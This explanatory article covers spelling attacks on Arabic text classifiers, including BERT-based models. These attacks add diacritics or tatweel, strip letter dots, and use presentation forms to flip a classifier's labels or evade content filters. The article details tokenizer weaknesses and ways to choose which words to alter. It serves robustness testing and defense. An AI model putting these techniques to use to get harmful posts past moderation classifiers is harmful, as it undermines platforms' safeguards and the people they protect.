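# Diacritic, letter-form and elongation attacks on Arabic text classifiers, and how to defend against them

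## How Arabic is written, encoded and read by a classifier

A text classifier is a program that labels text, for example as positive or negative, hateful or harmless, spam or not spam. A spelling attack alters a text's spelling so that the classifier assigns a different label but a person still reads the same message. Arabic gives writers unusually many ways to do this. They can add or omit vowel marks, stretch words with a filler character, remove the dots that distinguish letters, and mix dialect spellings with standard ones. Rom and Bar (2021), in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, noticed social-media users removing the dots from their posts to get past content filters, and judged that most native speakers could still understand the posts.

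Whether one of these attacks works depends on how it changes the stored text and how the software processes that text before a model classifies it.

Arabic is an official language in 22 countries and has more than 400 million native speakers, according to *Dotless Arabic Text for Natural Language Processing* (Al-Shaibani and Ahmad, 2024). Formal documents and news use Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Daily conversation and much of social media use regional dialects, which have no fixed spelling.

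### Letters, dots and optional marks

Arabic is written from right to left, and its 28 letters join to their neighbours in print as well as in handwriting. A letter's shape depends on whether it stands alone or comes at the start, middle or end of a joined group. Six basic letters (ا, د, ذ, ر, ز and و) join only to the letter before them, so one word can contain several groups. For example, كتاب (*kitāb*, "book") consists of three joined letters, كتا, and a separate ب.

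Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots. The letters ب, ت and ث (*b*, *t* and *th*) share one basic shape, with one dot below, two above and three above respectively. At the start or in the middle of a word, ن (*n*) and ي (*y*) take that shape too. These dots, called *i'jam* in Arabic, are part of the letter, as the crossbar is part of a Latin *t*. Text without them is called dotless text, and its bare shapes are called the *rasm*. Al-Shaibani and Ahmad reduced an inventory of 31 characters to 19 by removing the dots. Removing them also makes some words identical. Rom and Bar's examples include حبوب ("cereal") and جنوب ("south"), which both become حٮوٮ.

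The earliest Arabic writing used few dots because native speakers could work out the words from context. According to Al-Shaibani and Ahmad, scholars standardized the dots mainly to help non-native readers, after an earlier system had used dots to mark grammatical endings. Readers today can still use context to understand a post written without dots.

Diacritics (*tashkil* or *tashkeel*) are something else. The letters write consonants and long vowels, while diacritics are optional marks above or below a letter that supply the rest of the pronunciation. MSA commonly uses nine:

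- fatha, damma and kasra, for the short vowels *a*, *u* and *i*;
- three doubled forms of these at the end of a word, for *-an*, *-un* and *-in*;
- shadda, which doubles a consonant;
- sukun, which marks the absence of a vowel;
- dagger alif, for a long *ā* that has no letter of its own.

A word without diacritics can have several readings. Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild*, give the example of من, which can be *min* ("from"), *man* ("who"), *manna* ("he granted") or *mannun* ("a favor"). Educated adults nevertheless read such text without trouble. Elgamal and colleagues attribute this to the regular patterns on which Arabic builds its words, to common word orders and to the meaning of the context. Writers therefore keep diacritics for places where a misreading matters or where the reader is still learning. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2026), in *Do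 Diacritics Matter?*, tabulate how often they appear in the texts that Elgamal and colleagues had collected:

| Genre | Words with at least one diacritic | Diacritics per diacritized word |
|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 82.6% | 3.2 |
| Poetry | 53.8% | 2.1 |
| Novels | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT output | 5.3% | 1.9 |
| United Nations documents | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| News | 1.3% | 1.1 |

In news, about one word in 77 has a diacritic, usually just one, added as a hint to the reader. Inoue and colleagues describe user-generated content as largely free of diacritics too. Training data drawn from posts or news therefore contains very few fully diacritized words, although schoolchildren can read them.

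Hamza, the sign for a glottal stop, can be written alone, as ء, or as a mark on a carrier letter, as in أ, إ, ؤ and ئ. Inoue and colleagues don't class it as a diacritic because omitting it counts as a spelling error. Yet r12a's *arb details*, a set of reference notes on Arabic characters, describes hamza at the beginning of a word as rare in modern print, so ordinary text contains the same words spelled sometimes with أ and sometimes with plain ا. At the end of words, writers also interchange ي with its dotless counterpart ى, and ة, a common feminine ending, with ه. Such interchangeable letters are letter-form variants.

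Tatweel, or kashida, is a short horizontal stroke that lengthens the join between two letters and has no sound or meaning. Typesetters use it to fill a line, because Arabic typography tends to widen words where Latin typography widens spaces.

### The code points behind the shapes

A classifier receives numbers and no shapes. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, gives each character a number called a code point, which people write as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. These are the ones that matter for Arabic spelling attacks:

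| Characters | Code points | Treatment in Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| Base letters | U+0621–U+063A, U+0641–U+064A | One code point per letter in all its positions; the dots are part of it |
| Letters with hamza or madda: آ أ ؤ إ ئ | U+0622–U+0626 | Single code points, each equivalent to a carrier letter plus a mark |
| Eight of the nine diacritics | U+064B–U+0652 | Combining marks that follow their letter |
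| Madda and hamza as marks | U+0653–U+0655 | Combining marks |
| Dagger alif | U+0670 | Combining mark |
| Tatweel | U+0640 | A letter-like character, not a combining mark |
| Dotless shapes ٮ, ٯ and ں | U+066E, U+066F, U+06BA | Letters in their own right |
| Presentation forms | U+FB50–U+FDFF, U+FE70–U+FEFF | Chiefly one code point per shape or ligature, kept for old systems |

Unicode encodes a letter with its dots as a single character with no decomposition, so ت and ب are as unrelated to a computer as *t* and *b*. A letter with a vowel mark is always encoded as two characters. Software can therefore remove every diacritic by deleting characters of a certain class, but removing the dots from ت means replacing it with another letter, ٮ.

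Different character sequences can also look the same on screen. Shadda should come before the vowel mark on the same letter, but some people type it after, and Elgamal and colleagues note that a reader cannot see the difference. Persian has its own *yeh*, U+06CC, which looks exactly like the Arabic ي at the start and in the middle of a word and exactly like ى at the end. A writer with a Persian keyboard can therefore type a word that looks Arabic but matches nothing in an Arabic word list.

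In normal text, the letter ب is U+0628 wherever it stands in a word, and the font picks the right shape. Unicode Consortium's *Arabic Presentation Forms-B* (2025) lists four more code points for the same letter, one for each position, from U+FE8F to U+FE92. Using these presentation forms, someone can spell كتاب as U+FEDB, U+FE98, U+FE8E, U+FE8F, which looks like the ordinary word but shares no code point with it. The chart marks each form as a compatibility equivalent of the base letter, a looser relation than the canonical equivalence between أ and ا plus hamza. This difference affects the tokenizer.

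### A running example

The sentence هذا كتاب جميل (*hādhā kitāb jamīl*) means "this is a beautiful book". Arabic needs no word for "is", and the adjective comes last. A sentiment classifier should label the sentence positive, mainly because of جميل ("beautiful"). The sentence has eleven letters and two spaces.

| Version | Text | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday spelling | هذا كتاب جميل | 13 |
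| With diacritics | هَٰذَا كِتَابٌ جَمِيلٌ | 22 |
| With tatweel | هذا كتـــاب جميـــل | 19 |
| Without dots | هدا كٮاٮ حمٮل | 13 |

The diacritized version adds nine marks without changing the letters. Its first word contains a dagger alif because the usual spelling has no letter for the long *ā* in *hā-*.

The stretched version adds six tatweels in two places. Tatweel looks natural only where two letters already join, and the sentence has six such joins: one in هذا, two in كتاب and three in جميل. A writer can put any number of tatweels into each join.

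Removing the dots changes five of the eleven letters and adds none. ذ becomes د and ج becomes ح, both ordinary Arabic letters. The letters ت, ب and ي all become ٮ (U+066E), a character that modern Arabic does not use.

### From text to label

Most of the classifiers in this field are based on BERT, a neural network that Google introduced in 2018. Developers first pre-train such a model on a large body of text, where it learns to fill in missing words. They then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. When the classifier is used, a text goes through several steps before it reaches the network.

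The developer's own code first cleans the text. Rom and Bar, for instance, removed web addresses, user names and hashtags from tweets. Some pipelines then apply orthographic normalization, which rewrites variant spellings as one.

The tokenizer then converts the cleaned text into units from a fixed list. Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline*, the guide to a widely used software library, lists the steps in order as normalization, pre-tokenization, model and post-processing. Normalization here means character changes built into the tokenizer, which apply even if the developer has not considered them. Pre-tokenization cuts the text into words, in BERT's case at spaces and punctuation. The "model" here is the procedure that splits words into smaller pieces, and post-processing adds the markers that the network needs at the start and end of a text.

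The splitting matters most for spelling attacks. A subword tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word parts and single characters. The vocabulary of CAMeLBERT, an Arabic model, has 30,000 entries. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on to the end. It usually keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into several pieces. If at some point no entry matches, not even a single character, it replaces the whole word with the unknown token.

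Suppose that the vocabulary contains هذا, كتاب and جميل as whole words. The everyday spelling of the example then yields three pieces. The other versions fare differently:

- In كِتَابٌ a kasra stands between ك and ت, so the entry كتاب no longer matches. The word has seven code points, and in the worst case it breaks into seven pieces. Should the vocabulary lack one of the marks, the word becomes the unknown token.
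- In كتـــاب the tatweels separate ت from ا. The tokenizer might produce كت, some pieces for the tatweels, and اب. Neither fragment means "book".
- In the dotless version, هدا consists of ordinary letters and splits into known pieces, though not into the piece for هذا. The other two words contain ٮ. Rom and Bar found that CAMeLBERT's tokenizer had no entries for dotless letters of this kind and treated the tokens containing them as unknown. Such a tokenizer would pass on some pieces for "this" and two unknown tokens, with nothing left of "beautiful".

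The choice of character affects how the word is tokenized. A writer can also imitate a dotless ي in the middle of جميل with ى (U+0649), which has no dots in any position. The result, حمىل, looks the same as حمٮل, but its characters all occur in everyday Arabic, so a tokenizer would normally break it into fragments instead of marking it as unknown.

Many large language models avoid this all-or-nothing rule because their tokenizers can fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of producing unknown tokens. Compart's character listing gives the encoding of tatweel in UTF-8, the usual storage format, as the two bytes D9 and 80. Each diacritic also takes two bytes. Inoue and colleagues observed that the tokenizers of Jais, a family of Arabic-centred language models, split a single diacritic into several byte pieces because their vocabularies had no entry for it. This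 preserves the information but splits the word into many pieces. Fertility, the average number of pieces per word, rose with the amount of diacritics in every tokenizer they measured.

After the splitting, each piece has an identification number, and the network looks up a vector for it, the embedding. All unknown tokens share one embedding, so two unrecognized words look identical at this point, whatever they meant. The network's layers then combine the vectors of the whole text into a summary vector *h*. For each label *k* the classifier computes a score

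*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

where the weights *w*ₖ and the constant *b*ₖ come from fine-tuning. It outputs the label with the highest score. A respelling changes the pieces, the pieces change *h*, and the label flips if another score overtakes the original one. A change in the pieces alone is not enough. If the words around a damaged word point clearly to the same label, the original score may stay on top.

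BERT-type models usually accept at most 512 pieces, and software commonly cuts off the rest. A long post may therefore lose its ending if its words are split into more pieces.

### Accent stripping inside the tokenizer

A tokenizer's built-in normalizer removes some perturbations (small changes to a text that aim to alter a model's output) before they reach the network. The BERT normalizer has an option to strip accents, meant for cases such as turning *é* into *e*. According to the source code of *tokenizers 0.22.2* on docs.rs, the normalizer first applies NFD, a Unicode procedure that replaces each character with its canonical parts where it has any. It then deletes all nonspacing marks, which are combining marks that take up no room of their own on the line.

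Arabic diacritics belong to that class, and so do the hamza and madda marks that NFD splits off from their carriers. The effect on individual characters is as follows:

| Input | After NFD | After deletion of marks |
|---|---|---|
| ك with kasra | unchanged | ك |
| أ | ا + U+0654 | ا |
| إ | ا + U+0655 | ا |
| آ | ا + U+0653 | ا |
| ؤ | و + U+0654 | و |
| ئ | ي + U+0654 | ي |
| ء standing alone | unchanged | ء |
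| ة, ى and all dotted letters | unchanged | unchanged |
| Tatweel | unchanged | unchanged |
| Presentation form of ب | unchanged | unchanged |

A tokenizer with this setting converts the diacritized running example into exactly the everyday spelling, so adding diacritics to the sentence achieves nothing. The setting also erases some distinctions between words, such as when سأل ("he asked") becomes سال ("it flowed"). Tatweel remains because Unicode classifies it as a modifier letter, according to Compart. Dotted letters remain because they have no decomposition. Presentation forms remain because NFD applies only canonical equivalences, not compatibility ones. The related procedures NFKC and NFKD do replace presentation forms with base letters.

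Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* also lists accent stripping as a separate component and recommends using it with NFD. Without NFD, accent stripping would remove Arabic diacritics but leave the hamza in أ, because أ would still be a single character with no separate mark to delete.

Whether a tokenizer strips Arabic marks can depend on its lowercase option, even though Arabic has no capital letters. According to docs.rs, if the developer leaves the accent option unset, the normalizer copies the value of the lowercase option. By default, then, a tokenizer that lowercases Latin text also deletes Arabic vowel marks and hamzas, while one that preserves capitals keeps them. Two models with similar names can therefore differ. The safest check is to run كتاب and كِتَابٌ through the tokenizer and compare the token IDs. If they match, inserting diacritics cannot affect that model.

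The same normalizer has a cleaning option, on by default, that turns all kinds of whitespace into plain spaces and deletes control characters, which the code defines to include invisible formatting characters. One of these is the zero width non-joiner, U+200C, which breaks the join between two letters. An attacker who inserts it changes how the word looks on screen but not the tokenizer's output.

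### Five models

Five pre-trained models recur in the experiments on Arabic spelling attacks. Their training text differs, and with it the spellings that they have met.

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained on Wikipedia text in about a hundred languages; Rom and Bar describe the Arabic part of that text as small and limited to MSA. AraBERT is an Arabic-only model trained on much more Arabic text, also in MSA and largely from news. MARBERT was trained on about a billion Arabic tweets that mix dialects and MSA. Rom and Bar tested CAMeLBERT-Mix, the member of the CAMeLBERT family trained on MSA, dialectal and classical Arabic. XLM-T is XLM-R, a model pre-trained on web pages in 100 languages, trained further on roughly 200 million tweets in many languages.

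Models trained on tweets have probably been exposed to more stretched words, missing hamzas and dialect spellings than models trained on news. However, developers often clean the training text first. Inoue and colleagues cite the AraBERT and CAMeLBERT papers as examples of the common practice of removing diacritics in preprocessing. A model prepared this way has had little exposure to diacritized words, even if its sources were full of them, and it depends on the same cleaning when it is used. XLM-T inherits XLM-R's tokenizer and does not use the BERT normalizer, so findings about accent stripping in BERT do not apply to it.

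### Adversarial examples and black-box attacks

Rom and Bar define adversarial inputs as examples crafted to deceive a trained neural network at the time of use. For a classifier *f* and a text *x* that it labels correctly, an altered text *x′* is an adversarial example if *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*) while a human reader would still give *x′* the label of *x*. The condition on the reader excludes edits that change the correct label, such as replacing "beautiful" with "ugly" in the running example.

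The idea of such attacks came from image recognition, where researchers changed pixels by amounts too small to see. Changing text without changing its meaning is harder, because a single word matters far more to a sentence than a single pixel does to a picture. Jin and colleagues showed in 2020 that careful changes of wording could mislead BERT while people still understood the text. Respelling avoids part of the difficulty because it changes only how the words are written. In Arabic, readers can most easily understand text altered with tatweel, which has no meaning of its own. They have the most trouble when dots are removed, because a dotless word may have two readings and the context may not make clear which one the writer intended.

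Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which characters influence the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include a score for each label, the attacker can try many respellings and keep those that lower the correct label's score. The final label alone gives much less guidance. A user who posts a dotless message and waits to see whether the platform removes it has the least information, because they get one decision per attempt and don't know which model the platform uses or how it cleans the text first.

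## Designing a robustness test and reading its numbers

A robustness test compares the labels a classifier gives to ordinary texts with the labels it gives to respelled copies. The tester sets up the classifier as it runs in actual use, decides which edits to allow and how many, and picks the words to alter. The tester then runs the altered texts through the classifier, scores the labels, and checks that readers still understand the message. Published Arabic tests differ at nearly every step, so their percentages are hard to compare.

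### Fixing the pipeline

The test should cover every step from raw text to label. The documentation for AraBERT's software package, AUB MIND Lab's *AraBERTv2 / AraGPT2 / AraELECTRA*, recommends running the package's cleaning function on any dataset before training or testing. By default, the function deletes tatweel and eight diacritics, and shortens any run of three or more identical characters to two. With these defaults, AraBERT receives both كِتَابٌ and كتـــاب as كتاب.

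Running the code is safer than trusting its list of options. Dagger alif is not among the eight diacritics. In the AraBERT team's code on Hugging Face, a later step replaces it with a space, as it does every character outside a permitted set. The function therefore splits the fully marked هَٰذَا into ه and ذا. An attacker could split any word this way with a single dagger alif.

In other models, the tokenizer cleans the text. Keleg's copy of MARBERT's settings, in *Sentence-ALDi / tokenizer_config.json*, has lowercasing on and the accent option unset, which makes the BERT normalizer delete diacritics. *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type* (2021), which introduced CAMeLBERT, reports that the model's tokenizer neither lowercases nor strips accents. Both development teams removed diacritics from their training text, as *ARBERT & MARBERT* (2021) confirms for MARBERT. MARBERT's tokenizer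 therefore deletes added diacritics before they reach the network, while CAMeLBERT's passes them to a network trained on almost none. As a result, comparing the two models under this attack mostly measures the effect of a tokenizer setting.

A test that skips a step can also create failures that the deployed system does not have. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize* warns against sending raw text directly to the word-splitting step of a BERT-type model, because every token that does not exactly match a vocabulary entry then becomes unknown.

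### Allowed edits and a budget

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed four kinds of constraint on adversarial examples: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, overlaps with the original to a set degree, and does not look tampered with.

Respelling attacks usually give up correct spelling and keep the other constraints. How important it is to avoid suspicion depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues mention that people who download an illegal PDF know it has been altered and don't mind as long as they can read it. The same goes for followers of a user who posts without dots. But a scam message that imitates a bank has to look ordinary.

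The budget limits the number of edits. Alshemali and Kalita (2021), in *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic*, changed one or two letters in one word of each text, then repeated the test on five words. Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, changed one character in each of one, two or five words. Both teams used the same collection of book reviews, but Alshemali and Kalita report an average length of 60 words, while Laatyaoui and Saber cut the reviews to about 33. Five altered words are therefore about 8% of the text in the first experiment and 15% in the second.

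A test also needs a limit on attempts. If each random respelling independently flips the label with probability *p*, at least one of *k* respellings succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.2, an attacker succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and 89% of the time with ten.

Morris and colleagues showed how much such rules matter by rerunning two English synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, under identical constraints. Earlier publications had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but that was because its constraints were looser. In the rerun, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1% under loose rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones), although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

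### Choosing the words to alter

The simplest method picks words at random. It needs no access to the classifier's scores, so it is a fair model of an ordinary user. It also provides a baseline for judging more complex methods.

If the classifier returns a score *F* for the correct label, an attacker can find out which words the score depends on. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposed several formulas for this. The Replace-1 score of the *i*-th word is the drop in *F* when an unknown word *x′ᵢ* takes its place:

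R1S(*xᵢ*) = *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*, …, *xₙ*) − *F*(*x*₁, …, *x′ᵢ*, …, *xₙ*)

Alshemali and Kalita used this formula for Arabic and made the unknown word by inserting, deleting or replacing a random letter. They then tried every swap of a look-alike letter into the top-ranked word and kept the swap that lowered the correct label's score most.

The temporal head score measures what a word adds to the words before it, and the temporal tail score what it adds to the words after it:

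THS(*xᵢ*) = *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*) − *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

TTS(*xᵢ*) = *F*(*xᵢ*, …, *xₙ*) − *F*(*xᵢ*₊₁, …, *xₙ*)

The combined score is THS + λ·TTS, where λ is the weight of the tail score. Laatyaoui and Saber set λ to 1. Gao and colleagues designed the head score for networks that process a text word by word and can produce all the head scores in one pass. BERT processes the whole text at once, so each shortened text needs a separate query.

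SHAP, a method for explaining a model's predictions, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the words as players who jointly produce the score and averages what word *i* adds to every possible selection *S* of the other words:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *F*(*S* with *i*) − *F*(*S*) ]

To apply the formulas to هذا كتاب جميل, suppose a classifier gives the following scores for "positive" when some words are missing. For simplicity, we assume that a deleted word and an unknown word have the same effect.

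| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| هذا | 0.50 |
| كتاب | 0.54 |
| جميل | 0.92 |
| هذا كتاب | 0.55 |
| هذا and جميل | 0.92 |
| كتاب جميل | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.95 |

The formulas then give:

| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined, λ = 1 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| هذا ("this") | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| كتاب ("book") | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
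| جميل ("beautiful") | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.410 |

All of them put جميل first. The Shapley values are easy to interpret because they add up to 0.45, the difference between the classifier's output for the full sentence and its output for no words at all. For a text of 33 words, Replace-1 takes 34 queries and the combined score takes 66, but exact Shapley values would take 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, so software approximates them.

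Laatyaoui and Saber measured how much ranking words strengthens an attack. Accuracy fell by 2.24 percentage points when they altered one character in the word with the highest combined score, and by 1.20 points when they made the same kind of edit in a randomly chosen word. Both drops are small, possibly because the classifier was weak. They had fine-tuned bert-base-uncased, a model pre-trained on English, and it labelled only 74.08% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

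### Six attacks on five models

The main case for the following sections is *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (July 2026), in which Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad attacked AraBERT, MARBERT, CAMeLBERT-Mix, mBERT and XLM-T. They fine-tuned each model to label tweets as positive or negative, using about 16,000 tweets in MSA and dialect, with 1,080 of these kept for testing. On unaltered tweets, the models scored between 87% (mBERT) and 99% (MARBERT).

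| Attack | What it changes | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|
| Diacritics | Inserts vowel marks | No ranking |
| Visual | Replaces letters with similar-looking ones | No ranking |
| Phonetic | Replaces letters to imitate another dialect | No ranking |
| Masked word | Replaces words with synonyms that AraBERT proposes | Highest SHAP value first |
| Conjunctions | Replaces conjunctions with similar ones | Highest SHAP value first |
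| Paraphrase | Rewrites the sentence with a summarization model | Whole sentence |

Alajmi and colleagues used a SHAP setting that, as they describe it, masks one token at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so their ranking is close to Replace-1.

The three character attacks don't rank words by importance, so an attacker who did could probably cause the same damage with fewer edits. Alajmi and colleagues list word ranking as future work. The character attacks still depended on the classifier's output, because the team generated a separate set of altered tweets for each of the five models and reused only the paraphrases across all of them.

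The study's order of processing affects how its results apply to a deployed system. The researchers first removed digits, punctuation, emojis and non-Arabic characters, then ran Farasa, a program that splits Arabic words into prefixes, stems and suffixes. They describe the attacks as a later stage, applied to a subset of the dataset. In a deployed system, users send text that is already altered, and the software cleans it afterwards. The AraBERT team's code deletes diacritics and tatweel before it calls Farasa. With that code in place, AraBERT's fall from 94% to 2% under added diacritics could hardly have happened. For changed letters, the test may instead understate the damage, since Farasa would have to segment misspelled words and could add its own mistakes.

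Segmentation doesn't suit all five models equally either. AUB MIND Lab lists some AraBERT versions as trained on segmented text and others on whole words, and MARBERT's developers didn't segment the text before tokenizing it. Anyone who repeats the experiment should prepare the text for each model as its developers did.

### Counting successes

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the alteration. Attack success rate counts only the texts that it labelled correctly at first, and gives the share whose label changes. If *A*₀ is the accuracy before the attack and *A*₁ the accuracy after it, and no initially wrong label becomes right, then

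attack success rate = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀

If the attack happens to correct some labels, the true rate is higher than this. The paraphrase attack, which caused the largest average loss in the study, shows the difference:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Minimum success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 14% | 80 | 85% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 14% | 85 | 86% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 22% | 73 | 77% |
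| mBERT | 87% | 28% | 59 | 68% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 11% | 83 | 88% |

The average loss is 76 points. Alajmi and colleagues call MARBERT the most affected model, and it did lose the most points, but XLM-T lost a larger share of the labels it had got right.

These accuracies are also suspiciously low. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50%, so paraphrases that merely erased the opinion should leave accuracy near that level. An attack tailored to one model can push accuracy much lower because the attacker keeps searching until the label flips, but a shared set of paraphrases isn't tailored this way. Either many of the paraphrases reversed the opinion, or the set contains too many that someone chose because they fooled a model. The 76 points therefore give a sense of scale for the spelling attacks, but they are weak evidence about how the models handle faithful paraphrases.

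Laatyaoui and Saber's figures need a similar conversion. They attacked only reviews that the model had labelled correctly, yet their accuracies start at 74.08%, not 100%. They also report 696 successful examples for the one-word attack, which is about 2.24% of a test set of some 31,000 reviews, so the percentages must refer to the whole set. The attack success rate is therefore 2.24 / 74.08, or 3.0%. They then tried the 696 examples on a version of AraBERT, and 219 fooled it too. They report this as a transfer success rate of 31.47%, which is a share of the 696 earlier successes.

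Small samples make all of these numbers less precise. Alshemali and Kalita tested 1,280 reviews and applied McNemar's test, which compares the number of texts that go from right to wrong under attack (*b*) with the number that go from wrong to right (*c*). The statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). Every attack had a statistically significant effect, but significance is easy to reach here because an attacker who searches for failures makes *b* much larger than *c* by design.

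Alajmi and colleagues seem to have tested their retrained models on far fewer texts. All ten accuracies they report for these models under the diacritics and visual attacks are whole multiples of 1/115. AraBERT's 22.61%, for instance, is 26 out of 115. If 115 was the sample size, the margin of error is up to nine points either way, and smaller differences between models mean little.

### Distance and similarity

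Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. A computer finds it by filling in a table, in which row *i*, column *j* holds the distance between the first *i* characters of the original and the first *j* of the altered text. Where *i* or *j* is 0, the distance equals the other number. Every other cell takes the smallest of three values:

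- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion;
- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion;
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 for a replacement if the two current characters differ, or unchanged if they match.

The last cell holds the distance between the full texts. Dividing it by the length of the original gives the perturbation rate. The running example has 13 characters, including its spaces:

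| Change | Edits | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two diacritics, as in كِتَاب | 2 | 15% |
| Dots removed from five letters | 5 | 38% |
| Six tatweels | 6 | 46% |
| All nine diacritics | 9 | 69% |
| All eleven letters as presentation forms | 11 | 85% |

The rate is a poor measure of what a reader notices, since the presentation forms score highest and look like the original. It also depends on conventions. Two diacritics come to 18% if spaces are left out of the count, and dividing by the length of the longer text lowers the tatweel figure from 46% to 32%. Alajmi and colleagues attribute the high rates of their visual attack to replacements counting more than insertions, as if a replacement were a deletion plus an insertion. The formula they print counts either as one edit. If a replacement counted as two, the dotless sentence would score 77%.

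Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. An encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector, processes both versions, and the tester compares the vectors **a** and **b**. Cosine similarity is

cos θ = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Alajmi and colleagues also report an angular version of cosine similarity based on the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), 1 − θ/π with θ in radians. The two scales are easy to confuse. Vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common, have a cosine of 0 but an angular score of 50%. The paraphrases' average USE score of 61% corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.35. For mBERT's diacritized tweets, the study reports a cosine of 90% and a USE score of 68%. A cosine of 0.90 would be 86% on the angular scale, so the two figures must come from different vectors, and they imply different amounts of change.

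An encoder that scores similarity has its own tokenizer, which may mishandle altered Arabic just as the classifier's does. If it turns كٮاٮ into an unknown token, the similarity score drops even though a reader still recognizes "book". If it strips diacritics, two texts that differ only in their diacritics get a perfect score, even when a wrong diacritic changes the word. A similarity threshold is safe to use only after the tester has checked the encoder's tokens and compared its scores with readers' judgments.

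### Checking that the message survives

Adding two diacritics to كتاب ("book") can preserve the word or turn it into another. كِتَاب is still *kitāb*, "book", but كُتّاب is *kuttāb*, which means "writers" or a traditional Quran school. Both versions have a perturbation rate of 15%, even though only the second changes the word. Changing one letter's dots turns كتاب into كباب, "kebab", so the sentence now praises a beautiful kebab instead of a beautiful book. The correct label is still "positive", so a test that checks only labels would accept the edit despite the change in meaning.

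Alshemali and Kalita tried to avoid producing real words by discarding every altered word that appeared in either of two Arabic language resources, but some real words got through. In one of their printed examples, ممتع ("enjoyable") becomes مميع, which they describe as out of vocabulary but is an ordinary word for a thinner, as in "blood thinner". They did not test readability, but argued that most readers would understand the altered words, citing a finding that people read jumbled English about 11% more slowly. That finding concerns letters in the wrong order, whereas changing a dot in Arabic produces a different letter.

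Human checks can overturn a high attack success rate. Morris and colleagues asked judges whether the changes in a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. When they tightened TextFooler's constraints until judges agreed on average that the changes preserved meaning, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, for example from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also treats success rate alone as insufficient and adds an extensive survey of human readers. Both studies concern English word substitutions, so the size of the drop does not carry over to Arabic respelling.

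Morris and colleagues advise against asking judges how "similar" two texts are, because people may call sentences similar even when a single changed word has reversed the meaning. To test whether alterations look suspicious, they mixed real and altered texts and asked judges to tell which was which. Judges were right 69.2% of the time on TextFooler's examples, compared with 50% for random guessing.

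Laatyaoui and Saber ran a detection test in Arabic with 20 native readers. The readers saw 50 reviews with sound-based misspellings and the same 50 with look-alike letters, for 15 seconds each, and no reader saw both versions of a review. They detected 44% of the sound-based changes and 52% of the visual ones. If only one reader judged each version, those are 22 and 26 reviews out of 50, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test also measured only whether readers noticed a change, and a person can notice missing dots and still read the sentence without difficulty.

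When readers see respelled Arabic beside the original, they can tell from the original what the altered word should be. In a stricter check, the tester shows them only the altered text and asks them to write it in normal spelling and then label it. The tester can then count an attack as successful only if the classifier fails on a text that most readers restored correctly.

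## Adding and removing vowel diacritics

There are four ways to change the diacritics of an Arabic text. Adding every mark the grammar requires makes the text look like a schoolbook. Adding a few correct marks, as journalists do, prevents misreadings. An attacker or a faulty program can add wrong marks, and anyone can delete marks from a text that has them, such as a poem. None of these edits changes a letter, but they affect readers and classifiers differently.

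### One word in five spellings

Inoue and colleagues illustrate the role of diacritics with كاتب, which is read *kātib* ("writer") with a kasra under the ت and *kātab* ("he corresponded") with a fatha on it. Readers of the everyday spelling have to infer the word from context, but adding a single kasra, as in كاتِب, removes the ambiguity. The full spelling كَاتِب also has a fatha on the ك, which is redundant because the long *ā* after it already implies that vowel.

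Wrong diacritics can mislead readers. If a sentence about a writer contains كَاتَب, readers must choose between the diacritics and the context. Random diacritics can also produce unpronounceable sequences, such as كُاتْب. Adults read without diacritics every day, so they can probably ignore such marks, but neither Inoue and colleagues nor Alajmi and colleagues tested this with readers.

A BERT tokenizer that keeps diacritics treats them like any other characters. Suppose its vocabulary contains the whole word كاتب, the word beginnings كا and ك, the continuation pieces ات, ت and ب, and a continuation piece for each diacritic. Hugging Face's code for this tokenizer looks for the longest match first. Given كَاتِب, it tries all six characters, then the first five, four, three and two, and finds no match until it reaches ك alone. It then repeats the search from the fatha.

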